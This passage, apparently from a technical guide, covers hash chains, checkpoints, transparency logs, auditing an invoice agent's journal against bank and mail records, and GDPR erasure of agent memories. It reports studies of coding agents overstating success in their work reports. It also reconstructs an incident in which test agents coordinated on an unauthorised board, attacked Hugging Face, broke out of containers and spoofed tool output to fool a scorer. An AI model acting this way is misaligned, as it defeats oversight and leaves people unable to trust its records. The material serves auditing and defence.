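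Checkpoints can also reveal accidental changes. If the office restores its server from Monday's backup, the journal and the agent's state both return to Monday, so they still agree. The chain is valid, but the agent may repeat Tuesday's payments. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) describes the same danger when an attacker rolls back a system's state and log together. After every restart, the harness should compare the journal with the latest external checkpoint before the agent acts.

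If every digest also depends on a secret key, someone who can edit the file but doesn't know the key can't compute fresh digests. But an intruder who takes over the whole machine can find the key. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, therefore designed a method to protect the entries written before the intrusion. The machine derives a new key for each entry and destroys the old one, so the intruder finds only a key for future entries. This helps less against the clerk, who may have had access to the first key. Even with a secret key, *Safety Does Not Compose* needs a checkpoint to detect that entries have been cut from the end of the chain.

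### Proving one entry without showing the rest

Suppose the supplier wants proof that the journal contained entry 4118 on 4 March. With a plain chain, the office would have to show the supplier every entry from 4118 to the next checkpoint, including those about other suppliers.

A Merkle tree avoids this by combining digests in pairs. For entries 4117 to 4120, the harness computes four digests, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, one for each entry. It then computes *ab* = H(*a* ‖ *b*) and *cd* = H(*c* ‖ *d*), and combines these into the root, H(*ab* ‖ *cd*). The office deposits the root with the accountant.

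To prove that entry 4118 is present, the office gives the supplier the entry itself and the digests *a* and *cd*. The supplier computes *b* from the entry, combines it with *a* to get *ab*, combines that with *cd*, and compares the result with the accountant's root. The supplier never sees the other three entries. (The supplier could still guess at the text of entry 4117 and test each guess against *a*, so the harness should add a random number to every entry.)

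The proof grows slowly because each level of the tree adds only one digest. A tree over 10,000 entries has 14 levels above the entries, so the proof contains 14 digests of 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) reports this size for PunkGo, a system that logs what agents do on a user's own computer. A similarly short proof can show that June's journal begins with all of March's entries, unchanged.

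But an administrator can rebuild a tree as easily as a chain, and PunkGo doesn't defend against this, so the office still has to deposit the root with someone else.

### Signatures, timestamps and public logs

The accountant can sign each checkpoint she receives. A digital signature is a value computed with a private key, which anyone can check with the matching public key. It shows that somebody with the private key signed exactly this text. The reader has to trust the signer to guard the key and not to sign a second version later. If the office signs its own checkpoints, the clerk may be able to sign the rewritten journal too.

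A valid signature also doesn't show that a signed statement agrees with the journal. CATP issues signed receipts that repeat details from a log entry. Zhou made validly signed receipts that contradicted the entry, for instance on whether the agent had permission. The checking program accepted five kinds of contradiction until he changed it to compare each detail with the log.

*Spectrum of Liability* (2026), a paper on radio recordings as evidence after incidents at sea, points out that a hash chain fixes the order of entries but not their dates. For dates, the office can use a timestamping authority. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), known as RFC 3161, defines the usual procedure. The office sends only a digest, so the authority never sees the journal. The authority adds the time, signs both and returns the result, called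 a token. The token shows that the data existed before the stated time, but they may be much older.

Two tokens can narrow down when an entry was added. Suppose the harness stores a token from 16:45 in the journal, writes the payment intention, and gets another token for the latest digest at 17:00. The intention's digest depends on the earlier token, which nobody could have known before 16:45. The harness must therefore have added the intention between 16:45 and 17:00, whatever its own clock showed. *Spectrum of Liability* describes a system that stores tokens at the start and end of a recording and at regular intervals in between.

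The reader has to trust the authority's clock and its key. Adams and colleagues warn that if someone steals the key, nobody can trust any token signed with it. They suggest getting tokens from two authorities as one remedy. They also suggest renewing old tokens, because keys have a limited life.

RFC 3161 tokens also don't identify who requested them, so the office could keep two versions of its journal, get tokens for both every evening, and later produce whichever suits it. This is called a fork. A timestamp alone can't rule it out, but an accountant who expects one checkpoint each evening would notice a second.

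Anyone can audit a public transparency log. The best-known logs list the certificates that identify websites. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a draft from the IETF, an internet standards body, describes how Merkle trees prove that entries have only been added to such a log, never changed or removed. Someone who holds a signed promise that an entry will be included can demand proof that it was, and failure to supply that proof is evidence against the log's operator.

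The office would publish only its checkpoints. Readers would then need to trust the operator less. But an operator could show different lists to different readers, so readers would have to rely on people who watch the log and compare what they see.

### What Agent Flight Recorder measured

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested what each of these layers contributes. They generated an artificial log of 10,000 agent events and attacked it at ten positions: eight spread through the log, plus the last two events. They grouped the events into batches of 100 for the Merkle trees. For the outside anchoring, they recorded each batch's root on a blockchain, a public ledger kept by many computers.

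| Attack | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | With outside anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| edited event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| deleted event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| reordered events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| forked history | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The 90% means that the chain detected changes at nine of ten positions. It missed only changes to the last event, because no later event's digest depends on it. Random damage would rarely hit that event, but someone hiding a payment made a minute ago would target it.

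The Merkle trees closed this gap because the recorder had already fixed the digests of the final batch. The attacks evidently did not change those digests, since an intruder who can change them can also rebuild the tree. Events in an unfinished batch are not protected this way. Bindschaedler and colleagues add that, after a break-in, detecting that the end of a log has been cut off requires copies on another machine.

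In the fork test, the researchers used a separate recorder to make a second version of events, then compared it with the roots they had anchored for the original. Each version was consistent on its own, so only the anchored roots, which were an outside record, exposed the difference. A complete rewrite of the office's journal would also be consistent on its own, and only an outside record would expose it.

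The full system took a median of about 48 microseconds per event and used 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. Most of the extra time came from the hash chain. About one event in a hundred took about 30 milliseconds because the program was preparing a deposit. This overhead is negligible for the invoice agent.

Anchoring 100,000 events, with one deposit per 100 events, would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain, or $2.30 on a cheaper network that settles its transactions on Ethereum. An office that deposits one checkpoint on each of 250 working days would pay about $1,720 a year on the main blockchain, or 57 cents on the cheaper network. These prices assume particular fees and exchange rates, which fluctuate.

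### Choosing who holds the checkpoint

The study didn't compare a blockchain with simpler outside records, so its results support anchoring in general rather than blockchains specifically. Which record to use depends mainly on whom the eventual reader will trust.

| Where the record is | What the reader has to trust |
|---|---|
| log on a separate machine | that machine's administrator |
| write-once storage | the storage provider, and that the office can't lift the block on changes |
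| digest emailed to the accountant | that she is honest and nobody in the office can change her mailbox |
| timestamping authority | its clock and its key |
| public transparency log | its operator, and the people who watch it |
| blockchain | that the network keeps running and doesn't reverse old records |

In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) puts the log on a machine for which the agent has no password, to keep the agent out. Kodathala acknowledges that if an administrator rewrote the entire log, the change could be detected only by comparing the log with a digest kept elsewhere.

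Write-once storage prevents changes to saved data for a set period. If the harness copies the journal there throughout the day, the original survives an attack on the server. A checkpoint proves that something has changed but doesn't show what the journal used to contain, so the office needs a copy of the journal as well as the digests.

Bindschaedler and colleagues conclude that a hash chain with write-once storage is enough for an internal audit. Where two organisations have agreed on an auditor, they think a transparency log or a timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain. A blockchain is useful when the parties to a dispute never agreed on whom to trust. For example, a supplier who doubts the office's journal and trusts neither the office's accountant nor its storage provider can still compare the journal with a digest on a public blockchain.

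Even then, the supplier must know which blockchain account belongs to the office, or the office could anchor two histories under two accounts. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that each recorder publish its account in advance. A court might also accept a timestamp from an established authority that the parties had never agreed on, so few accounts offices are likely to need a blockchain.

For the invoice agent, a hash chain, a write-once copy and an evening email to the accountant should be enough. Zhou's checkpoints are under 200 bytes, so they fit easily into an email. They only help detect changes if someone regularly compares them with the journal.

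Anyone buying a system advertised as tamper-evident should ask where it sends its checkpoints. CATP prepares them but has no service that publishes them regularly. The release that Mahaboob Ali and colleagues describe can connect to an outside store but doesn't include one. In *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses*, dos Santos (2026) rates the audit log of his own security-testing agent as only partly adequate because the version he tested had no outside anchoring.

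Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. Their recorder protects only the events that reach it. If a payment never reached it, or reached it with a false amount, every digest would still be correct.

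## Checking whether the journal is complete and true

An auditor needs a record from a source other than the harness to check whether the harness recorded everything the agent did and whether its entries were true.

### Why a seal can't prove completeness

Suppose the office claims that every payment the agent made in March went to a confirmed account. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that hash chains, signatures and checkpoints on the office's own entries cannot establish a claim like this. The proof compares two possible histories of March. In the first, the agent made 412 payments, all to confirmed accounts. In the second, it also made a 413th payment, to an unconfirmed account, and the harness left that payment out of the journal.

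1. The journal contains the same entries in both histories. The numbering has no gap, because the harness never gave the extra payment a number.
2. Digests and signatures depend only on the entries, so they are the same too, and so is the checkpoint that the accountant holds.
3. An auditor who reads only these records must therefore give the same verdict in both histories.
4. "Supported" would be wrong in the history with the extra payment, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the other. The only verdict that is never wrong is "undecidable".

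One payment to an unconfirmed account is enough to contradict the claim that every payment went to a confirmed one, provided the list of confirmed accounts is complete. But supporting the claim takes a record that would have shown any such payment, like the bank's statement. Similarly, if only the harness recorded that the finance manager approved a payment, the journal could look exactly the same had she never heard of the payment.

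Zhao assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them, and that outside parties such as a bank keep accurate records. But harnesses can also invent entries, so an auditor should confirm even incriminating ones with the bank.

### What deployed harnesses record

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands, for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. None keeps one. Thirteen have nothing similar, and the other three have an append-only log that the framework writes itself. One of those logs has a checksum, which the framework also computes.

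A language model read the source code and had to quote the file and line supporting each verdict. A model from another company also found no such record and agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts. People rechecked only the verdict the models disagreed on, and agreed with the stricter model. The sample excludes Claude Code because its source code isn't public.

The researchers then gave the coding assistant aider a hash chain over its own record and made it write false entries as it ran. In 14 runs aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain was valid in all 28 runs.

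Another harness, SWE-agent, lost content without any interference. It accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sent three, SWE-agent rejected the reply and prompted the model for a single call, but it saved neither the reply nor its own rejection message. It also dropped calls whose arguments it rejected. This happened in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, and all the resulting records looked complete. If the office agent's harness worked this way, the model could propose three payments and the journal would show only the one it proposed after the rejection.

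Such losses may be uncommon. Dai and colleagues examined 365 unaltered records from five harnesses and found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent. But a reader can't tell from a record alone whether it is misleading.

### What a reader can tell from one record

To measure how much a careful reader can establish from the records, Dai and colleagues ran the five harnesses on fourteen programming tasks. Eight tasks reproduced failures from real production systems, and six came from a standard collection of software bugs. Three language models and a group of people then read the records and had to identify the fault and say whether anyone had altered the record.

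The models also had to quote the passages behind their answers and say what kind of evidence each passage was. A program then looked up who had written each passage and counted it as corroborated unless it was the agent's own words. This standard is generous because tool output that the harness itself filed also counts.

| Reader | Named the fault | Evidence it called corroborated | Evidence that was corroborated | Altered records flagged | Clean records flagged |
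|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 87% | 69% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74% | 96% | 41% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 94% | 48% | 49% | 20% |
| people, by majority | 11 of 14 | – | – | 37% | 10% |

The records were clearly useful, since the models named the fault in at most 17% of runs when they had only the final code. But all three models overrated their evidence, by 18 to 55 percentage points. They evidently treat an agent's statement that "the tests pass" much like the output of a test.

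Each altered record had one change: a missing passage, a rewritten one (such as a failed test reported as passed) or an invented one. The researchers refined these changes until Claude Sonnet 5 itself, shown both versions side by side, picked the altered one only 57.5% of the time. The detection rates therefore apply to careful forgeries, and clumsy ones would be easier to spot.

False alarms make these readers weaker in practice than the detection rates suggest. If 5% of an office's records contained a careful alteration, about a third of Sonnet's alarms would be correct, and about a tenth of Gemini's.

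Omissions were especially hard to notice. When the researchers asked Sonnet and DeepSeek whether aider's records were faithful, Sonnet called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek doubted 8 of the 14, and 11 of 14 faithful ones. Invented sentences were easier to notice, and Sonnet flagged all 14 records containing one when asked about faithfulness. When asked only what had happened in those runs, it repeated the invented sentence every time as the agent's own report.

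This weakness carries over to tools that explain an agent's behaviour. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) generate explanations from the trace alone and assume it contains enough to reconstruct what the agent did.

### Comparing the journal with a second record

A harness has to call the model and act on its surroundings, so Dai and colleagues record both. One recorder logs every request to the model and every reply, while another logs every process that starts and every file that changes. A separate program, outside the harness's control, writes both logs into a second record.

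Software then compares the two records. Anything found only in the second record is an omission from the harness's record, and anything found only in the harness's record is an invention or a rewrite. Each file format needs a rule of 15 to 26 lines of code for splitting the record into comparable pieces, and a list of exemptions for text that the harness legitimately writes itself.

The comparison found all 28 of aider's falsehoods, which its hash chain had missed. For a stricter test, the researchers fixed every rule and exemption before running three harnesses with GPT-5.5. The comparison reported 64 of 66 alterations and never wrongly reported invented text in the 84 clean records. It reported missing text in 15 of those records because SWE-agent had really lost tool calls. In a later test of two more harnesses under the same rules, it reported 52 of 56 alterations and again never wrongly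 reported invented text in 56 clean records.

On another set of records, which the researchers had not used when they wrote the splitting rules, the comparison detected 109 of 115 alterations. The false-alarm rate on that set is less certain because it depends on the exemptions. The software flagged 37 of 115 clean records with the exemptions named beforehand, but only one with exemptions that the researchers added after reading the records. It flagged most of the 37 because the last tool output of a run never goes back to the model and so has no counterpart in the model traffic. A builder should expect to spend some time on exemptions before the alarms reliably indicate real problems.

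The researchers also gave a model the rules and the second record, and asked it to add fabrications that the comparison would miss. All 65 attempts with new text failed. All 35 attempts that repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record succeeded, because the software checked only whether the sentence had occurred. Allowing each recorded sentence to match only once stopped this, but caused false alarms on 2 of 21 clean records from one harness. Payments need this fix because otherwise one real transfer of 4,800 euros could match two journal entries.

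### What the second record can miss

A harness can also pass false results to the model. In 14 runs, the researchers changed any failing test output to a pass before it reached either the model or the record. The log of model traffic then contained the same false result. The process log exposed all 11 cases where a test had failed, because it had stored the test's exit code, a number that shows whether the test passed. The process log doesn't keep the output itself, so it would not reveal a changed amount in a bank's reply.

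The comparison finds differences between two records, so it can't detect an action that is missing from both. Dai and colleagues assume that the harness can't write to the second record or reach the model by another route. They enforced this only in the GPT-5.5 runs, where the recorder was the harness's only connection to the outside. In the office, the harness may submit a payment over the network without starting a new process or changing a file. The recorders would then capture the model's request to pay, but not the harness's message to the bank.

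Whoever runs the recorders could also rewrite the recorders' log. To check for this, the researchers retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls in the GPT-5.5 runs, and every copy matched the log. An office whose provider keeps such copies could do the same. The experiments covered only programming tasks that took at most seven minutes, so nobody knows how many exemptions a year of invoices would need.

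### How well agents describe their own work

Most people read only the agent's closing message and never open the journal. Two studies tested these messages using SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions between coding agents and real developers.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared the final reports of 5,115 sessions with the tool calls in their logs. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. A model that read only the report and tried to list the kinds of action taken scored 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

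Both figures largely reflect how short the reports are. The median session had 59 actions and the median report contained four claims. The researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so four claims can cover at most 7% of 59 actions. The figures show how little a reader learns about the process, but they are not evidence that the agent hid anything.

When an agent followed its announced plan, the sequence of steps in its report resembled what it had done. More worryingly, the further it departed from the plan, the more the report resembled the plan instead. For example, an office agent that had planned to check an account and then pay, but only paid, might write a report that reads like the plan. The researchers compared sequences of action types, such as reading and writing, so they can't say how often the resulting statements were false.

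Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, measured false reporting more directly. One researcher checked 435 reports against the earlier conversation and tool results, and another verified the labels. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports, or 37%.

The researchers separately classified 339 claims from cases where a user had objected and the agent had admitted the problem. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated its success. In many of these cases, the agent had done real work. One agent announced "Done" after merging the changes, passing 225 tests and uploading the result to the wrong place. Another reported that a new version was "deployed and healthy" when the health check had tested the old one. The office agent would make the same mistake if it told the supplier that the money had arrived when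 the bank had only accepted the payment order.

Software can find many of these claims by comparing the report with the log. The detector that Yang and colleagues built with GPT-6 Astra caught 87% of unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same model caught only 60% when they simply asked it to find such claims. In the study by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, an older and smaller model judged 67% of a sample of claims supported, while a person who read the same logs accepted 36%, so the researchers drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. An office should try a checker like this on a few dozen of its own reports before relying on it.

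These checkers treat the log as the truth, so if an agent truthfully mentioned a tool call that SWE-agent had dropped from the log, the checker would probably mark the statement as unsupported.

### Reconstructing the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows what investigators can learn from agents' records when the agents were trying to falsify them. OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which agents break into deliberately vulnerable software and retrieve a piece of text, the "flag", as proof. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of a message board that the agents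 had set up without permission, with more than 70,000 messages and files.

These records support a fairly detailed account. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The board started on the evening of 8 July. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet on the morning of 10 July, and by the afternoon of 11 July the agents were running their own code on the company's servers. Their reasoning suggests they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, because many had received impossible tasks.

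At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, were false in places. The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, so they developed a way to break out of their containers and replace part of the system that runs tool calls. A transcript could then show one command when another had run. In one test, the transcript shows a command that should have printed "REAL", but the output is "SPOOFTEST". Every case METR noticed was a small trial like this one, but it couldn't rule out more elaborate ones.

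In these cases the agent had caused the harness to receive false output, which the harness recorded accurately. A log of model traffic would match the false transcript, because the model had sent the first command and received the false output. Only a log of the processes that ran could reveal the difference, and only if the agent couldn't access it.

Other parts of the account are uncertain for more ordinary reasons. METR had to reconstruct the timestamps in its charts, so the times may be slightly wrong. A small share of the activity is missing from the data. When a container was reset, the latest part of its transcript disappeared, so a successful attempt to erase evidence this way might have left no trace. Many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators don't know why. The investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they delegated most of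 the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable".

OpenAI supplied the transcripts and the board, set the dates under investigation and could redact non-public information. METR states that, apart from redactions it points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. The investigators returned twice to examine larger sets of data, and each time they revised the report substantially. Until the third visit, they thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project, but it was part of an agent's name. An auditor should therefore ask early how many runs there were and what share of them the supplied records cover.

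At least one date has support from outside OpenAI. Hugging Face reports that it cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and the transcripts show them losing access at that time.

### Auditing the invoice agent

The office agent is easier to audit because the bank and the mail provider keep their own records. Suppose an accountant wants to check the agent's work from 9 March 2026, when version 2 of the payment policy took effect, to the end of the month. Under that policy, the agent may pay more than 1,000 euros only if the supplier has confirmed its account by email within the previous two days. Payments over 5,000 euros also need the finance manager's approval.

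1. **Write down the claim before looking at any records.** Zhao requires the policy and its version, the actions and period, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. Here the claim is that every payment the agent submitted from 9 to 31 March met version 2 and paid a received invoice once.
2. **Get each record from whoever wrote it.** The bank statement should come straight from the bank and the mail log from the mail provider, since the clerk could edit a copy. The journal should come from write-once storage. The statement should run a few days into April to include payments that the agent submitted at the end of March.
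3. **Check the journal's chain against the accountant's checkpoints.** If this fails, compare the journal with the write-once copy before going on.
4. **Go from the bank to the journal.** Find an intention and an outcome for every outgoing payment, with the same key, amount and receiving account. A payment with no match is missing from the journal, or somebody else made it.
5. **Go from the journal to the bank.** Find exactly one bank payment for every outcome marked "paid". Ask the bank about every intention without an outcome.
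6. **Do the same with the mail log.** Match every email in the journal to one that the server handled, and the reverse. Check that the invoices and account confirmations arrived when the journal says they did.
7. **Check the approvals with the person who gave them.** The finance manager's own mailbox is evidence of her approval. The harness's copy of her email shows only what the harness stored.

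Comparing totals would be quicker than matching individual payments, but it could miss a problem. If the journal lacks a real payment of 640 euros and contains an invented one for the same amount, the totals agree. Plain code can match all the payments, so the accountant doesn't need to take a sample. The result might include these cases:

| Item | Journal | Bank | Mail server | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
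| invoice 1075, €2,300 | paid 12 March, account confirmed 11 March | paid 12 March to that account | invoice and confirmation arrived | meets the policy |
| invoice 1107, €3,900 | paid 23 March, account confirmed that morning | paid 23 March to that account | last confirmation arrived 11 March | breaks the policy |
| payment of €640, 17 March | no entry | paid through the agent's login | no invoice | undecidable |
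| invoice 1083, €210 | paid 16 March | no payment | reminder from the supplier, 30 March | false outcome, still owed |
| email to a supplier, 24 March | no entry | – | sent from the agent's mailbox | missing entry |

Only invoice 1107 contradicts the claim. This finding depends on the absence of an email, so the accountant must check that the mail log is complete for 21 to 23 March. The checkpoint helps explain the false date. If the journal no longer matches the checkpoint from the evening of 23 March, somebody changed the journal later. If it does match, the false date was already there that evening, and only the mail server's log could have exposed it.

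The accountant cannot tell whether the agent made the 640-euro payment, because the clerk also knows the agent's bank password. Zhao gives a similar, invented teaching example in which a mail gateway shows four emails but the agent's signed log shows only three. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its usual path, the log may have lost it, or a person may have used the account. The office can avoid this doubt by giving the agent a bank login that nobody else can use. The accountant should report the gap and say which missing record would have explained it, rather than accuse the agent.

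A match between the journal and the bank's records doesn't show that a payment was right. The May and June payments to the fraudster would match, because the agent made them and the harness recorded them correctly. Only comparing the account paid with the supplier's confirmed account would reveal the fraud. The bank's and mail provider's records also don't show why the agent paid, so to check the model outputs in the journal, the accountant needs the log of model traffic or the model provider's copies.

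Some actions may appear in none of these records. The agent could enter a supplier's details in a web form, or pay with a card that belongs to another account. Zhao concedes that no record can rule out an action that bypassed every recorded path. The builder can reduce the risk by blocking all network connections except those to the bank, the mail server and the model, and by sending the allowed traffic through a recorder that the agent can't change. The audit report should then list the routes that the audit covered.

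Zhao hasn't tested the method, but proposes a test that an office can run on a copy of its own system. A tester plants known violations, deletes some entries and recomputes the chain, and removes one of the outside records. The tester then counts the violations the accountant finds and the honest payments she wrongly flags, and checks whether she answers "undecidable" when the evidence is gone.

Once the matching works, the office can run it every night. The office would then have found the false confirmation for invoice 1107 by 24 March, two days before anyone could expect the accountant to ask. Zhao recommends that a second record contain only the fields that the decision rule needs. For payments, these are little more than amounts, accounts, dates and keys. A full log of model traffic would duplicate every email the agent has read, including those about employees' pay and sick leave.

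## Keeping, limiting and erasing records about people

On 14 April 2026, a supplier emails invoice 1171 to the office agent and apologises for the delay, explaining that its bookkeeper, Jana Krüger, is on sick leave after an operation and won't be back until June. The harness copies the email into the journal as entry 7350. The agent pays the invoice and writes the note "Krüger ill until June, expect late invoices from this supplier." Ms Krüger doesn't know that the agent exists.

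### What a payment journal reveals about people

Most people in the journal do not use the agent. The finance manager does, and the times of her approvals show how late she works. Expense claims name the customers who came to dinner. A monthly transfer from an employee's wages to a creditor shows that the employee is in debt. Each entry may be harmless alone, but a complete, dated series can let a reader follow somebody's illness or divorce.

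An agent with memory can also lead people to reveal more. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026), a language model played users with attributes taken from US census data, who talked to a support agent over several sessions. The agent gave better answers when it consulted its memory, but more could be inferred about the users, and the difference grew with the number of sessions. In the paper's example, a user mentions changing shifts, the agent later takes this for granted, and the user confirms it and adds a detail, which the agent also stores. A short instruction not to state or presuppose personal attributes reduced the leakage to about the level without memory and lowered answer quality only slightly.

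Anonymising the users' messages or the memory did not have this effect, but some systems still rely on placeholders. *DP-MemView* (2026) describes one that replaces private details with labels before sending text to a cloud service, then restores them locally. This hides names from the service, but "[PERSON] is on sick leave after an operation" still identifies the only bookkeeper at a small supplier.

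Under contextual integrity, a test proposed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, information should flow only as the setting in which people shared it would allow. That depends on whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it passes. Secrecy is also the wrong test for the remark about Ms Krüger, since her employer deliberately told a customer about her health to explain a late invoice. If the customer's finance manager asks why the invoice was late, the agent can probably repeat the explanation. If the agent mentions the illness when a rival supplier asks whether the firm is reliable, it passes the same information to the wrong recipient on the wrong terms.

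In tests on the Enron mail, agents made this kind of mistake in ordinary use. *PersistBench* (2026) tests for a similar fault, "cross-domain leakage", in which stored memories have an unintended influence on an answer. An entry about a person therefore needs two more fields: why the office received the information and who may see it. Code can then keep the remark out of the context whenever the agent writes to anyone who may not see it. Somebody still has to fill in the fields correctly, and a model given that task will make mistakes.

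### How much outsiders have extracted

An outsider may be able to get stored records by asking the agent for them. In *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) tested two GPT-4o agents, each with 200 stored records. With 30 queries, the researchers recovered 50 past user queries from a health-records agent and 26 from a shopping agent.

All users shared one store in that test. Separate stores would have prevented the attack, but they don't protect against a malicious tool, because agents often include retrieved memories in the requests they send to tools. *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that such a tool extracted 80.0% of a user's records with no limit on how often the user triggered it, and 47.0% after 20 triggers.

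Those agents ran on GPT-5 mini. Since neither study used a model released in 2026, the office shouldn't treat the percentages as estimates for its own agent. The office can still limit the damage by having the harness, not the model, assemble each request to a tool. A bank needs an amount, an account and a reference, and the harness can block anything else.

### Duties to delete and duties to keep

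The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable living people, so it protects Ms Krüger, with extra protection for her health data, but not the supplier as a company. The EU's AI Act adds duties to keep logs.

| Provision | Duty | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 5 | use personal data only for stated purposes, hold no more than these need, and keep it in identifiable form no longer than they need | longer storage for archives, research and statistics |
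| GDPR, Article 15 | tell people on request what data the office has about them, why, and for how long, and give them a copy | the copy must not harm other people's rights |
| GDPR, Article 17 | erase data on request, for instance when the office no longer needs it | data that the law requires the office to keep, or that it needs for legal claims |
| AI Act, Article 12 | build high-risk systems so that they log events automatically | high-risk systems only |
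| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | providers and users of high-risk systems keep the logs they control for at least six months | other law may set a different period, especially data protection law |

The two laws conflict less than it seems, because the six-month minimum doesn't apply where data protection law provides otherwise, and a log of events doesn't have to contain every email in full. The logging duties probably don't apply to the invoice agent, since the Act classes systems as high-risk by what they do, and its list includes screening job applicants but not paying suppliers. The duties don't apply to anyone yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses on the list and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

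Tax law is the office's stronger reason to keep records. An office in Germany, for example, generally has to keep invoices and payment vouchers for eight years. The office must therefore keep the invoice in entry 7350, but it has no reason to keep that entry's remark about an operation.

A court can also stop deletion. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers wanted the logs as evidence in their copyright lawsuits against OpenAI. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days, but for several months it had to keep many that users believed were gone. In October 2025, the judge ended the general duty, effective 26 September. The publishers could still use the logs already preserved, and OpenAI had to keep preserving logs from certain accounts the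 publishers had flagged.

A builder should plan for a legal hold, which suspends deletion for a defined set of entries. The harness can keep these entries out of retrieval so that a lawsuit doesn't extend how long the agent uses them. The office also shouldn't promise that it will always delete data by a certain date.

### Erasing a remark from the record

On 8 June, Ms Krüger learns about the agent and asks the office to erase what it has stored about her health. *MemPrivacy* (2026) cites research in which users asked for ways to inspect, edit, delete and categorise an agent's memories. Ms Krüger has no account, so a settings page wouldn't help her. The office needs a procedure for handling requests sent by letter, and it normally has one month to respond.

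1. **Decide what has to go.** The data protection officer checks who is asking and keeps the invoice. A lawyer might count the apology as a business letter, which German law generally requires the office to keep for six years. Suppose she decides that it isn't one.
2. **Stop using the remark.** The harness removes entry 7350 and everything linked to it from retrieval while the search goes on.
3. **Find the other entries.** Searching for "Krüger" will miss an email that says "our bookkeeper is still in hospital".
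4. **Find what the agent made from them.** This includes its note, the April summary and the embeddings of both.
5. **Find the remaining copies.** They may be in caches, backups, the write-once copy of the journal, the log of model traffic and the model provider's own logs. The GDPR generally requires the office to tell anyone to whom it disclosed the data about the erasure.
6. **Delete or correct.** The harness deletes the note and rewrites the April summary from the remaining entries. If Ms Krüger had never been ill, the office would have to correct the claim wherever it had repeated it.
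7. **Test the result.** A tester questions the agent and searches the stored files.

The third step is harder than it looks. *MemCut* (2026) is a benchmark of 456 secrets, each accompanied by other records that contain traces of it and by similar but unrelated records. Across five memory designs and four models, finding the candidate records was one bottleneck.

For the fourth step, the harness can follow the same links it used to trace the fraudster's email. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) includes this step in its definition of deletion, which covers the matching content and every message derived from it. According to the paper, providers let users delete prompts, sessions or single facts, but not what the model has since built on them. Ding and colleagues call a deletion that leaves derived messages in place a "retrieval edit".

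In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) measured how much information survives erasure. They planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in ten long conversations and had a language model summarize the conversations and extract facts from them. Then they erased the original messages in several ways and gave an attacker every file and all the current keys.

| Method of erasure | Secrets the attacker recovered |
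|---|---|
| marking the message as deleted | 70 of 71 |
| destroying the message's own key | 67 of 71 |
| also erasing what was derived from it, judged by similarity | 13 of 71 |
| also erasing everything the model wrote with the message in view | 0 of 71 |

The 67 secrets survived only in the summaries and facts that the model wrote. In the third row, the attacker recovered only the topic, for example that somebody had a new door code. For Ms Krüger, revealing the topic alone would be a problem.

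Ameur and colleagues used open models with at most seven billion parameters. A larger model might copy details more or less often, which would change the second row but not the last row, because the last row follows from how the method works.

### Testing whether the erasure worked

Questioning an agent is not enough to check that a record has been erased. Ameur and colleagues gave Mem0 six messages containing three secrets, then searched its memory for their topics and deleted every match. No live memory mentioned a secret afterwards, so questioning the agent would have revealed nothing wrong. But all three secrets were still on the disk, because Mem0's history database keeps the text of deleted memories.

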